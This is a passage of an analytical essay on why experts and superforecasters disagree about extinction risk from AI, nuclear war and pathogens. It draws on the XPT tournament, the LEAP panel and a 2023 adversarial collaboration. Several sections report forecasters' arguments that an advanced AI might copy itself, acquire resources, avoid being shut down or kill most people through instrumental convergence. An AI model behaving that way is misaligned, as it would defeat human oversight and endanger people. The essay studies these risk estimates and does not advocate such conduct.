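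Those widths allow a rough test of whether the AI and nuclear ratios really differ. Suppose the nuclear experts' median is as uncertain as that of the general x-risk experts, a group of similar size. Suppose also that the AI experts' upper bound is three times their lower bound, and that the superforecasters' upper bound is twice their lower bound on each risk. If the errors are independent, they combine on the log scale to a factor of about three in either direction. On extinction, the AI ratio is 1.06 times the nuclear ratio, but the true figure could be from about a third to just over three. On catastrophe, it is 2.8 times the nuclear ratio, with a range from about 0.95 to 8.4, which barely includes 1, meaning no difference.

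The real uncertainty could be smaller, because the same superforecasters answered both sets of questions and some of their errors would cancel. It could also be larger, because the participants' forecasts weren't independent. A proper test would use the individual forecasts, which the institute has made available. It would repeatedly draw samples of forecasters, ideally whole teams at a time, and recalculate the ratios for each sample.

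The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research outside the journals, published two evaluations of the tournament report in 2024. The suggestions included more statistical measures and inference, meaning calculations of how far results might be due to chance, and a formal analysis of whether dropouts had biased the results. About half of the experts had dropped out, so such bias could have affected the size of the gaps between experts and superforecasters. After the peer-reviewed version came out in 2025, The Unjournal used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to compare the two versions. Claude concluded that the researchers had not carried out several major suggestions, including the one about inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted. It invited the researchers to respond, but no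 reply appears under its comment.

For AI, a survey after the tournament offers one check on the effect of dropouts. The 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered it gave median estimates of 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both medians are well below those of the full groups, but their ratio is 8.9, close to the original 7.9, so the ratio seems more stable than either median.

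The AI gap is much smaller among the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts. In the top fifth of each group, the ratio of experts' to superforecasters' estimates was 1.6 for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 2.7 for extinction. However, only five experts were in that top fifth. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to hold middling views, so selecting them would probably narrow the gap on any subject.

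Chance and small samples matter less for the claim that participants disagreed more about AI overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports less disagreement about nuclear risk than about AI, and the individual forecasts from all participants support this. Excluding answers of exactly zero, forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, a ratio of roughly 400,000. For nuclear extinction, the ratio was under 6,000. Yet the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians was almost the same on both risks, so the extra disagreement about AI must be largely within the groups.

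### Newer forecasts of AI risk

Experts' estimates of AI risk may have moved closer to superforecasters' since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast an AI catastrophe, as the XPT had defined it, for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

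| AI catastrophe by | XPT experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

An expert's overall forecast should lie between their forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, provided that those two cover the range of what they expect. For 2100, that would put the LEAP experts below the 12% forecast in 2022, even though AI had advanced a great deal since then. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that anyone became less worried, because the two groups were different people and the LEAP experts had not spent months debating extinction.

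The published summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so the new gap ratio is unknown. If the superforecasters' median were still 2.13%, as it was in 2022, the ratio would be between 0.9 and 4.7, compared with 5.6 in the XPT. But they had seen the same four years of progress as the experts and may have changed their forecasts too. Without their new median, we can't tell whether the gap on an AI catastrophe is still larger than the gap on a nuclear one.

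LEAP does give medians for both groups on a much smaller AI disaster, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried about it. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Ratios are a poor measure of disagreement about events this likely, since even 100% is only about 1.4 times 70%. But the implied chances of no such event are also close, at 38% for the experts and 30% for the superforecasters. Both groups also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035.

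The XPT's superforecasters and nuclear experts also nearly agreed about a nuclear attack that kills 1,000 people. On both AI and nuclear risk, the large gaps appear when the question is about an event that kills a large part of humanity. But the AI figures for small and large disasters come from different panels four years apart, so some of the contrast may reflect what people learned about AI in between.

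## Does the gap follow knowledge of the subject, or membership of the expert group?

On nuclear catastrophe, the gap follows membership of the expert group. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance by 2100 at 8%, and so did the experts from other fields, while the superforecasters put it at 4%. Knowledge of the subject may matter more for extinction, where the nuclear experts' estimate was nearly three times that of the experts from other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute published medians for five groups, including college graduates who answered a survey alongside the tournament:

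| Nuclear risk | Nuclear experts | Non-domain experts | General x-risk experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 4% | 3.08% | 1.83% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 8% | 7.24% | 4% | 10% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.12% | 0.071% | 0.17% | 0.01% | 1% |
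| Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.19% | 0.7% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Attack killing over 1,000 by 2024 | 2% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Attack killing over 1,000 by 2030 | 4.5% | 6% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

If the gap followed knowledge of the subject, nuclear experts would be more worried about nuclear war than other experts are. They weren't more worried about a nuclear catastrophe, and their medians for 2030 and 2050 were slightly below those of the non-domain experts. They also had the lowest medians of the three expert groups for a nuclear attack that kills more than 1,000 people, though only four nuclear experts, twelve non-domain experts and five general x-risk experts answered that question.

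About 30 of the 45 non-domain experts who answered the question on nuclear catastrophe were probably AI experts, because every participant had to answer the main questions on existential risk and 30 AI experts answered the one on AI catastrophe. AI experts therefore seem to have been about as worried about a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear specialists were. The institute doesn't give the AI experts' nuclear median separately, so it could be somewhat above or below 8%.

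This result shows that the gap can appear without knowledge of nuclear weapons. It doesn't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are the unusual group, because the expert-group and superforecaster explanations both predict it.

### The extra gap on extinction

For extinction by 2100, the nuclear experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters'. Experts from other fields fell in between. Their median was 2.6 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' was 2.9 times theirs. On a logarithmic scale, that puts them 47% of the way from the superforecasters to the nuclear experts. For 2030 and 2050, they were nearly 80% of the way.

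The remaining difference between nuclear experts and other experts could be due to chance. If their medians are as uncertain as those of similarly sized groups on extinction from any cause, the true ratio between them could be from about 1.1 to 7.7.

Still, the groups differed in how likely they thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. For 2100, the ratio of each group's median extinction estimate to its median catastrophe estimate is about 1/10 for the general x-risk experts, 1/15 for the nuclear experts, 1/42 for the non-domain experts and 1/54 for the superforecasters. The non-domain experts agreed with the nuclear experts about the chance of a catastrophe, but were closer to the superforecasters about the chance that one would lead to extinction. The groups are in the same order for 2030 and 2050, although the non-domain experts are less close to the superforecasters.

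Of the expert groups, general x-risk experts gave the highest estimates of nuclear extinction risk, even though they do not specialise in nuclear war. Perhaps the relevant knowledge is about extinction. A specialist in missiles and alliances may know little about whether survivors could grow food after a nuclear winter, while someone who studies human extinction may have spent years on that question. But people may also choose to study human extinction because they already think it likely, and we can't tell from these medians whether the belief or the study came first.

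### AI and pathogens

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives median AI forecasts only for AI experts and superforecasters, so we can't use it to compare AI experts directly with other experts on AI. But the forecasts for all causes together offer a clue.

The median estimate across all the experts for the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%. If about 73 experts answered, as they did for nuclear catastrophe, at least 37 of them gave 6% or more. There were only about 30 AI experts, so even if all of them gave 6% or more, at least seven other experts must have as well. The number of other experts who did was probably much larger, because only about half of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 3% or more.

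Dangers other than AI probably don't explain why experts outside AI put the total risk of extinction at 6%. The nuclear experts gave nuclear extinction a 0.55% chance, and the biorisk experts gave extinction from pathogens about 1%. Many experts who didn't work on AI therefore probably gave extinction from AI a much higher chance than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Working on AI doesn't seem necessary for a high estimate of AI risk, though AI experts may still have given higher estimates than the other experts.

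The evidence on pathogens hints at the opposite, a large effect of specialism. Williams writes that every type of expert, including non-domain experts, considered pathogens less likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The non-domain experts gave nuclear extinction 0.19%, so their estimate for pathogens should be lower than that, and less than a fifth of the biorisk experts' estimate. However, the biorisk experts' figure for pathogens is higher than the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons, so the ranking doesn't hold between the specialists, and it may be no more reliable for the non-domain experts.

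### Worry about one risk and worry about others

Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of risk from pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement calls the estimates "highly correlated across topics" but gives no figure for the correlation.

A correlation like this could arise simply because experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most risks. Even if worry about AI told us nothing about worry about nuclear war within either group, combining the groups would create some correlation. We can estimate how much for extinction by 2100, using powers of ten because the forecasts vary so widely:

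- The experts' median is higher than the superforecasters' by 0.90 powers of ten on AI (a factor of 7.9) and 0.87 on nuclear war (a factor of 7.4).
- If the groups are equal in size, this difference creates a covariance of 0.90 × 0.87 / 4 = 0.196.
- The middle 90% of individual forecasts span about 5.6 powers of ten on AI and 3.8 on nuclear war. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on this scale, the standard deviations are about 1.70 and 1.14.
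- The resulting correlation is 0.196 / (1.70 × 1.14) = 0.10.

A correlation of 0.1 is low, so most of the correlation that the institute found must exist within the groups. Some superforecasters must be more worried than others about several risks at once, and the same must be true of the experts.

This makes the expert-group explanation more plausible. Worry about disasters in general seems to vary widely between people, so recruiting experts who were moderately more worried than average would be enough to create the gaps. The groups' medians differ by only about half a standard deviation on AI extinction and three quarters of one on nuclear extinction.

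The risks may be connected, as Karger argued in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, so the worried participants were not necessarily biased. For example, someone who believes governments are bad at cooperating would reasonably give higher estimates for several dangers.

### Who signed up as an expert

The institute invited applicants through universities, companies, think tanks and its professional contacts, and about 500 people applied to join the tournament. Two analysts classified them by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect, and more closely associated with effective altruism. He contrasted this with the approach of Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, whose surveys start from a defined list of computer science authors. Such a survey can still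 be skewed if only the worried authors reply, but readers at least know which population it was meant to cover.

The roughly 42% of experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup could have produced the AI gap on their own. If the experts who had never attended one gave the same range of answers on AI extinction as the superforecasters, then about 70% of these non-attendees, or 41% of all the experts, would have answered below 3%, judging by how widely participants' answers varied. For the experts' median to reach 3%, nearly four fifths of the attendees would have had to answer above 3%. This calculation applies the attendance rate of all the experts to the AI experts, who may have attended more or less often.

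Effective altruism explains the nuclear gap less well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that people in the movement usually rate nuclear extinction as less likely than the XPT's experts did. Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known thinkers on existential risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly a century at 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The XPT's experts on each risk put the chance of extinction at 3%, 1% and 0.55%. If they had taken their views from the movement, we would expect their nuclear figure to be below Ord's too, especially since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. But it was more than five times as high, while the superforecasters' 0.074% was close to his.

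The nuclear gap also remained in the 2024 survey, which recruited specialists more broadly. Both the specialist and superforecaster explanations can account for that result, but only the superforecaster explanation can also account for the agreement between nuclear and non-domain experts on catastrophe in the XPT.

### Who dropped out

Seventy-two of the 89 superforecasters and 39 of the 80 experts completed all four stages of the tournament, which matches the reported dropout rates of 19% and 51%. But the results still include many of the experts who dropped out. The medians for nuclear catastrophe cover 73 experts, at least 34 of whom must have missed one or more stages. Dropping out therefore changed the group behind the experts' median less than one would expect from the 51% rate. It also means that the "final" medians include many experts who missed part of the debate.

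Karger thought dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall forecasts. Those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and he thought those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either. His argument is harder to defend for extinction from pathogens, because half of the biorisk experts were missing from the final survey.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave ordinary reasons for losing interest. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and felt no connection with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. Such frustrations would drive away busy people whatever they believed about extinction, so the high dropout rate among experts is weak evidence that those who joined were unusually open to strange ideas. The commenter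 who raised that possibility also proposed a more direct test, giving all participants a personality questionnaire.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute compares the best fifth of each group with the whole group:

| AI risk by 2100 | All AI experts | Best fifth of AI experts | All superforecasters | Best fifth of superforecasters |
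|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

The AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction than the median superforecaster. If predicting forecasts well is a sign of good judgement, this suggests that the most capable AI experts largely agreed with the superforecasters, and that knowledge of AI doesn't by itself lead to high estimates. But these experts, the top fifth of the AI group, were only five people.

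Some people may also have predicted the groups' views well because people often assume that others think as they do. If that were the whole explanation, the people who best predicted both groups' views should have had estimates between the groups' medians, which were 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction. In both groups, the best predictors' own estimates were below that range, so there must be another cause. The scoring could be one. If it measured errors in percentage points, as the 2024 nuclear survey may have done, low guesses would have been safer than high ones.

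The superforecasters scored higher than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. The two groups predicted the experts' estimates about equally well. The institute notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so a high score may partly measure familiarity with that community and its low estimates.

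Some evidence suggests that people who predict others well also make more accurate short-run forecasts, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. If the superforecasters' higher scores reflected better general judgement, we might expect them to have done better on the questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed 38 such questions and found that the two groups performed about equally well.

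### Are the superforecasters the unusual group?

The superforecasters had the lowest median of the five groups on all eight nuclear questions in the first table. The public had the highest median on the six questions about catastrophe and extinction. Taken at face value, this supports the superforecaster explanation, since people with no special interest in existential risk were closer to the experts.

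The public's answers on extinction are hard to read as literal probabilities, though. The median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and still 1% by 2050, which would mean no added risk over twenty years in which the superforecasters' median rose tenfold. The public also gave AI and nuclear war the same 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying that extinction is impossible, so many of these answers may mean "unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

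Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about why the public's estimates fell so far once people saw the odds of other rare events. One thought people give lower estimates when they answer with odds, such as "one in a million", than when they answer with percentages. Another thought the list of very rare examples mattered more, and proposed testing this by showing some people very rare events as percentages and others mostly common events as odds.

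Examples can also raise estimates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that about one in 300,000 die from lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000. This is one person's answer to one question, but it shows how an example can improve a forecast of a rare event.

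An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, partly because most experts already had considered views. The first commenter agreed but thought the effect could still be large, and imagined that switching to odds might cut superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. For AI extinction, that would turn the experts' 3% into about one in 333,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% into about one in 263,000, and the gap would be gone. The format is a more serious worry for extinction than for nuclear catastrophe, where the medians are 4% and 8%, because people have some practice with probabilities of that size.

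Other forecasters may be a better comparison than the public. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website open to anyone, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.99% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 1.9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their extinction figure is five times the superforecasters' and about two thirds of the AI experts'. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, both did very well in forecasting contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and both gave AI risk higher odds than the average superforecaster did.

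The example of these forecasters suggests that skill at forecasting doesn't necessarily lead to low estimates. Karger also described the superforecasters' estimates of extinction as at the lower end of the academic literature, and the experts' as roughly in line with it. Both comparisons make the superforecasters look unusual. But people who publish estimates of human extinction tend to be worried about it. The commenter also acknowledged that forecasters in the same online communities may influence each other's views on AI.

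## Do the two groups disagree for the same reasons in each field?

The gaps on extinction from AI and from nuclear war are almost the same size, but they arise at different points in the forecast. The chance of extinction is roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. The gap ratio can be split in the same way:

| Risk, by 2100 | Gap ratio, extinction | Ratio for a catastrophe | Ratio for a catastrophe becoming extinction |
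|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 3.8 | 27 |

On AI, experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen, while on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens they disagreed more about how much worse a catastrophe would get. This breakdown is rough because it comes from dividing one group median by another, and the pathogen row uses estimates from seven experts.

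Participants' written arguments can help explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute took them from summaries that the XPT's teams wrote, and looked for the arguments that separated high forecasts from low ones. But some superforecasters gave high forecasts and some experts gave low ones, so these arguments did not necessarily separate the two groups.

### Nuclear weapons

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. For a nuclear catastrophe, the most common answer in the XPT was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some then excluded the Second World War as an exception, which returned the count to zero. One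 team wrote that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Even forecasters who agreed that no catastrophe had happened didn't agree on how to estimate the risk from that. Some used the rule of three, by which an event that hasn't happened in *n* years probably has an annual chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year, and at that rate a catastrophe by 2100 would be almost certain, so the rule excludes very little. We can't tell from the historical record which group is right either. If the risk is constant, the superforecasters' estimate of 4% by 2100 implies that the world had a 96% chance of getting through the last 77 years without a catastrophe, and the experts' 8% implies a 92% chance.

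Forecasters with higher estimates put more weight on near misses during the Cold War, such as false alarms and crises, and on how badly some leaders behaved in them. Some listed the incidents and gave each one a chance of ending in nuclear war. The result depends heavily on which incidents they included and what chance they gave each one. Ten incidents at 1% each imply about a 10% chance of war over the period, while five at 0.2% each imply about 1%. Governments may also be keeping some incidents secret.

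This dispute may help explain the gap between the groups. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the gap ratio was far larger for accidental detonations and false alarms than for deliberate attacks. We would expect this if specialists took near misses more seriously, although the survey had no question about how participants counted them.

Nuclear winter probably matters more for the risk of extinction than for the risk of catastrophe. Bombs alone would be unlikely to kill everyone, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Someone who doubts nuclear winter can therefore still expect a war to kill a tenth of humanity, but has little reason to expect extinction.

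For example, suppose two forecasters both give a 6% chance of a large nuclear war. They agree that the war would have a 50% chance of being a catastrophe without a severe nuclear winter and a 100% chance with one, and that a severe winter would have a 10% chance of causing extinction. They disagree only about how likely the war is to cause a severe winter, with one saying 10% and the other 50%. Their estimates of a catastrophe are then 3.3% and 4.5%, and their estimates of extinction are 0.06% and 0.3%. Because of this one disagreement, the second forecaster's estimate is about 1.4 times the first's for catastrophe and 5 times the first's for extinction.

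Participants had several reasons to doubt the models of nuclear winter. Soot from volcanoes may be a poor guide to soot from burning cities, and the models' results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. One team noted that most of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. It couldn't tell whether frightening models had led them to campaign or their campaigning had led them to produce frightening models.

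### Pathogens

The XPT's participants gave no reasons for their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, so the arguments Williams reports come from related questions, such as the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity.

Here too, forecasters disagreed about what to count. For natural pandemics of that size, teams proposed annual rates from 0.1% to 0.5%, depending on the period they chose and how far they trusted centuries-old records. Those rates imply a 7% to 32% chance of such a pandemic by 2100. Forecasters then adjusted for modern conditions. Travel spreads disease faster, and older populations are more vulnerable. But many of the worst past epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, and few such populations remain in a connected world.

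Some forecasters counted only confirmed and successful biological attacks, while others included attempts, suspected attacks, and groups that would have used a biological weapon if they had had one. Most chose the narrow definition, which made the base rate zero on most of these questions. Laboratory escapes raised the same problem, since forecasters could include or leave out suspected cases and near misses.

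They also disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough. Most teams expected technology to make the work easier and open it to more people, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence.

Forecasters also disagreed about whether anyone would want such a weapon. Many saw little use for one, because it is expensive to develop, can't be aimed, and has no record of success, while bullets and bombs are readily available. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want it as a deterrent, that a group trying to kill everyone wouldn't care about aim, and that genetic targeting might one day make aiming possible.

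Experts and superforecasters probably didn't differ because they disagreed about how useful biological weapons are. If the experts had thought these weapons more useful, they should have expected more large attacks, but they expected fewer attacks that kill over 100,000 people. Disagreement about how hard pathogens are to engineer may better explain the gap. It fits the experts' much higher odds that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and their greater worry about engineered pathogens than natural ones. But this is a guess based on their forecasts, since nobody wrote down a reason.

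### The collaboration on AI

The reasons for the disagreement on AI are much better documented. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the project that brought 22 concerned and sceptical people together in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

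Participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the lowest forecast in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%). Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the political response to AI, because governments and the public had begun to pay attention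 after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, or didn't understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different worldviews, which affected more than their opinions about AI.

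The researchers found moderate evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and people may be able to summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But if ignorance of the arguments had been the main cause, eight weeks of engaging with them should have changed people's views more.

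Different expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement about AI. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

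That result is less surprising given that a forecast already includes what a person expects to learn. Someone who gives 0.1% today can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise their forecast to 1%, since that alone would put today's figure above 0.1%. The median sceptic would go to 1%, ten times higher, if METR found those abilities, but the sceptics didn't expect METR to find them.

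### Long-run expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for the explanation that the two groups have different long-run expectations. Both groups thought that powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

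The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without physical abilities would struggle to take control of resources. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The sceptics put the chance of this at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

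The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Humans could then die because they were in the way, even if the system had no goal of harming them. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely. They pointed out that an AI could have many different goals, that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data might pick up human values.

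Over a thousand years, the two groups came close to agreeing. They gave these medians for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people's lives very bad:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' forecasts are closer when they cover a wider range of harms and a longer period, and the wider range accounts for most of the agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues are therefore partly right to conclude that the groups expected similar amounts of harm at different times. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. For any of the outcomes in the table by 2100, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. The sceptics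 were more worried about one of the milder outcomes, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, which they put at 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

The groups still disagreed about mass death. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. So the difficulty of killing the last survivors, which sceptics often mentioned, can explain only part of the gap. The XPT's medians also support this, because AI experts and superforecasters differed little on how likely an AI catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

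### Worldviews

The worldview explanation matters most for comparing AI with other risks, because a worldview should also affect forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger linked this explanation to the XPT's finding that people who worried about one risk tended to worry about others.

Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive alongside a more intelligent species. Which assumption a forecaster starts from can affect the result more than any single estimate. With five independent events, each at even odds, the chance of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and about 97% if all five must go right for it to survive.

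The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one that would change the sceptics' forecasts most was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, it was whether several well-known researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this suggests that the dispute goes beyond facts about AI.

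Several of the sceptics' arguments about AI resemble arguments about other risks. XPT forecasters with low estimates doubted untested models of nuclear winter, and the sceptics doubted untested theories of how AI would behave. In both debates, people suspected that the theories' developers had been too committed to their conclusion. Participants also expected some people in remote places to survive a nuclear war, as the sceptics did for an AI disaster. Confidence that people will respond and adapt appears in the sceptics' arguments about AI, in the XPT's discussion of pandemics, and in Good Judgment's project on climate change.

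The evidence for a general worldview comes almost entirely from what people said about AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues present it as observations, not a detailed analysis. Part of the disagreement over starting points may be specific to AI. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. That comparison gives no reason to expect a nuclear war to kill everyone.

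How the organisers chose participants also limits what the project can explain. They looked for people who disagreed strongly, and the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 167, compared with 7.9 for extinction in the XPT. A committed AI safety researcher and a firm sceptic may disagree for different reasons than the median AI expert and the median superforecaster do.

### Is part of the disagreement specific to AI?

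If superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk because they expected advanced AI to arrive late, that would explain part of their disagreement with experts about AI, but not about nuclear war, since nuclear weapons already exist. In a survey after the XPT, FRI asked participants to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. In one version of the question, this meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. In the other, it meant AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

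| Chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI only, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| By 2100, if growth passes 15% by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3.0 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if growth passes 15% by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 rose more than fourfold under either assumption, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. At face value, different expectations about when AI will arrive explain some of the gap, and a longer deadline removes much of the rest.

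However, the original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the AGI question asked for the chance of human extinction without specifying a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for all experts, the same as in the AGI row for 2100. Participants may well have had AI in mind, but some of the fourfold rise could come from including other causes.

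The second scenario also shows that the disagreement isn't only about timing. Of the 22 participants in the later collaboration, ten said such fast growth by 2070 would raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would make society more vulnerable to AI.

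The XPT's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts, which are weaker evidence of something specific to AI. Karger and colleagues see these forecasts as a sign that these people were looking for confirmation of their views, since their short-run forecasts were not extreme. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

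These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. Similarly, in the 2024 nuclear survey, the experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' median forecast gave the highest estimates.

Forecasters haven't tested nuclear and biological risk as thoroughly. The closest test for nuclear war is the 2024 survey's question about a conflict between Russia and the United States. Assuming that conflict would leave the fivefold gap almost unchanged. For biology, the later study of AI and epidemics asked forecasters to assume various AI abilities, but experts and superforecasters roughly agreed beforehand, so there was little gap to explain.

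The Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question whether a similar collaboration on another subject would end the same way. Nuclear extinction would be a useful test, because people with high and low estimates already agree that the severity of nuclear winter matters a great deal. They might find a shared crux more easily than the two groups did on AI, but they would still have to agree on what evidence could settle it in the absence of a nuclear war.

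## Where the answers are known, which group was closer?

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the XPT questions whose answers are now known. AI experts came closer on the AI questions, and superforecasters did on climate technology. Outcomes can help show which group is biased, at least on questions that resolve soon enough, but a similar gap between the groups on several risks doesn't.

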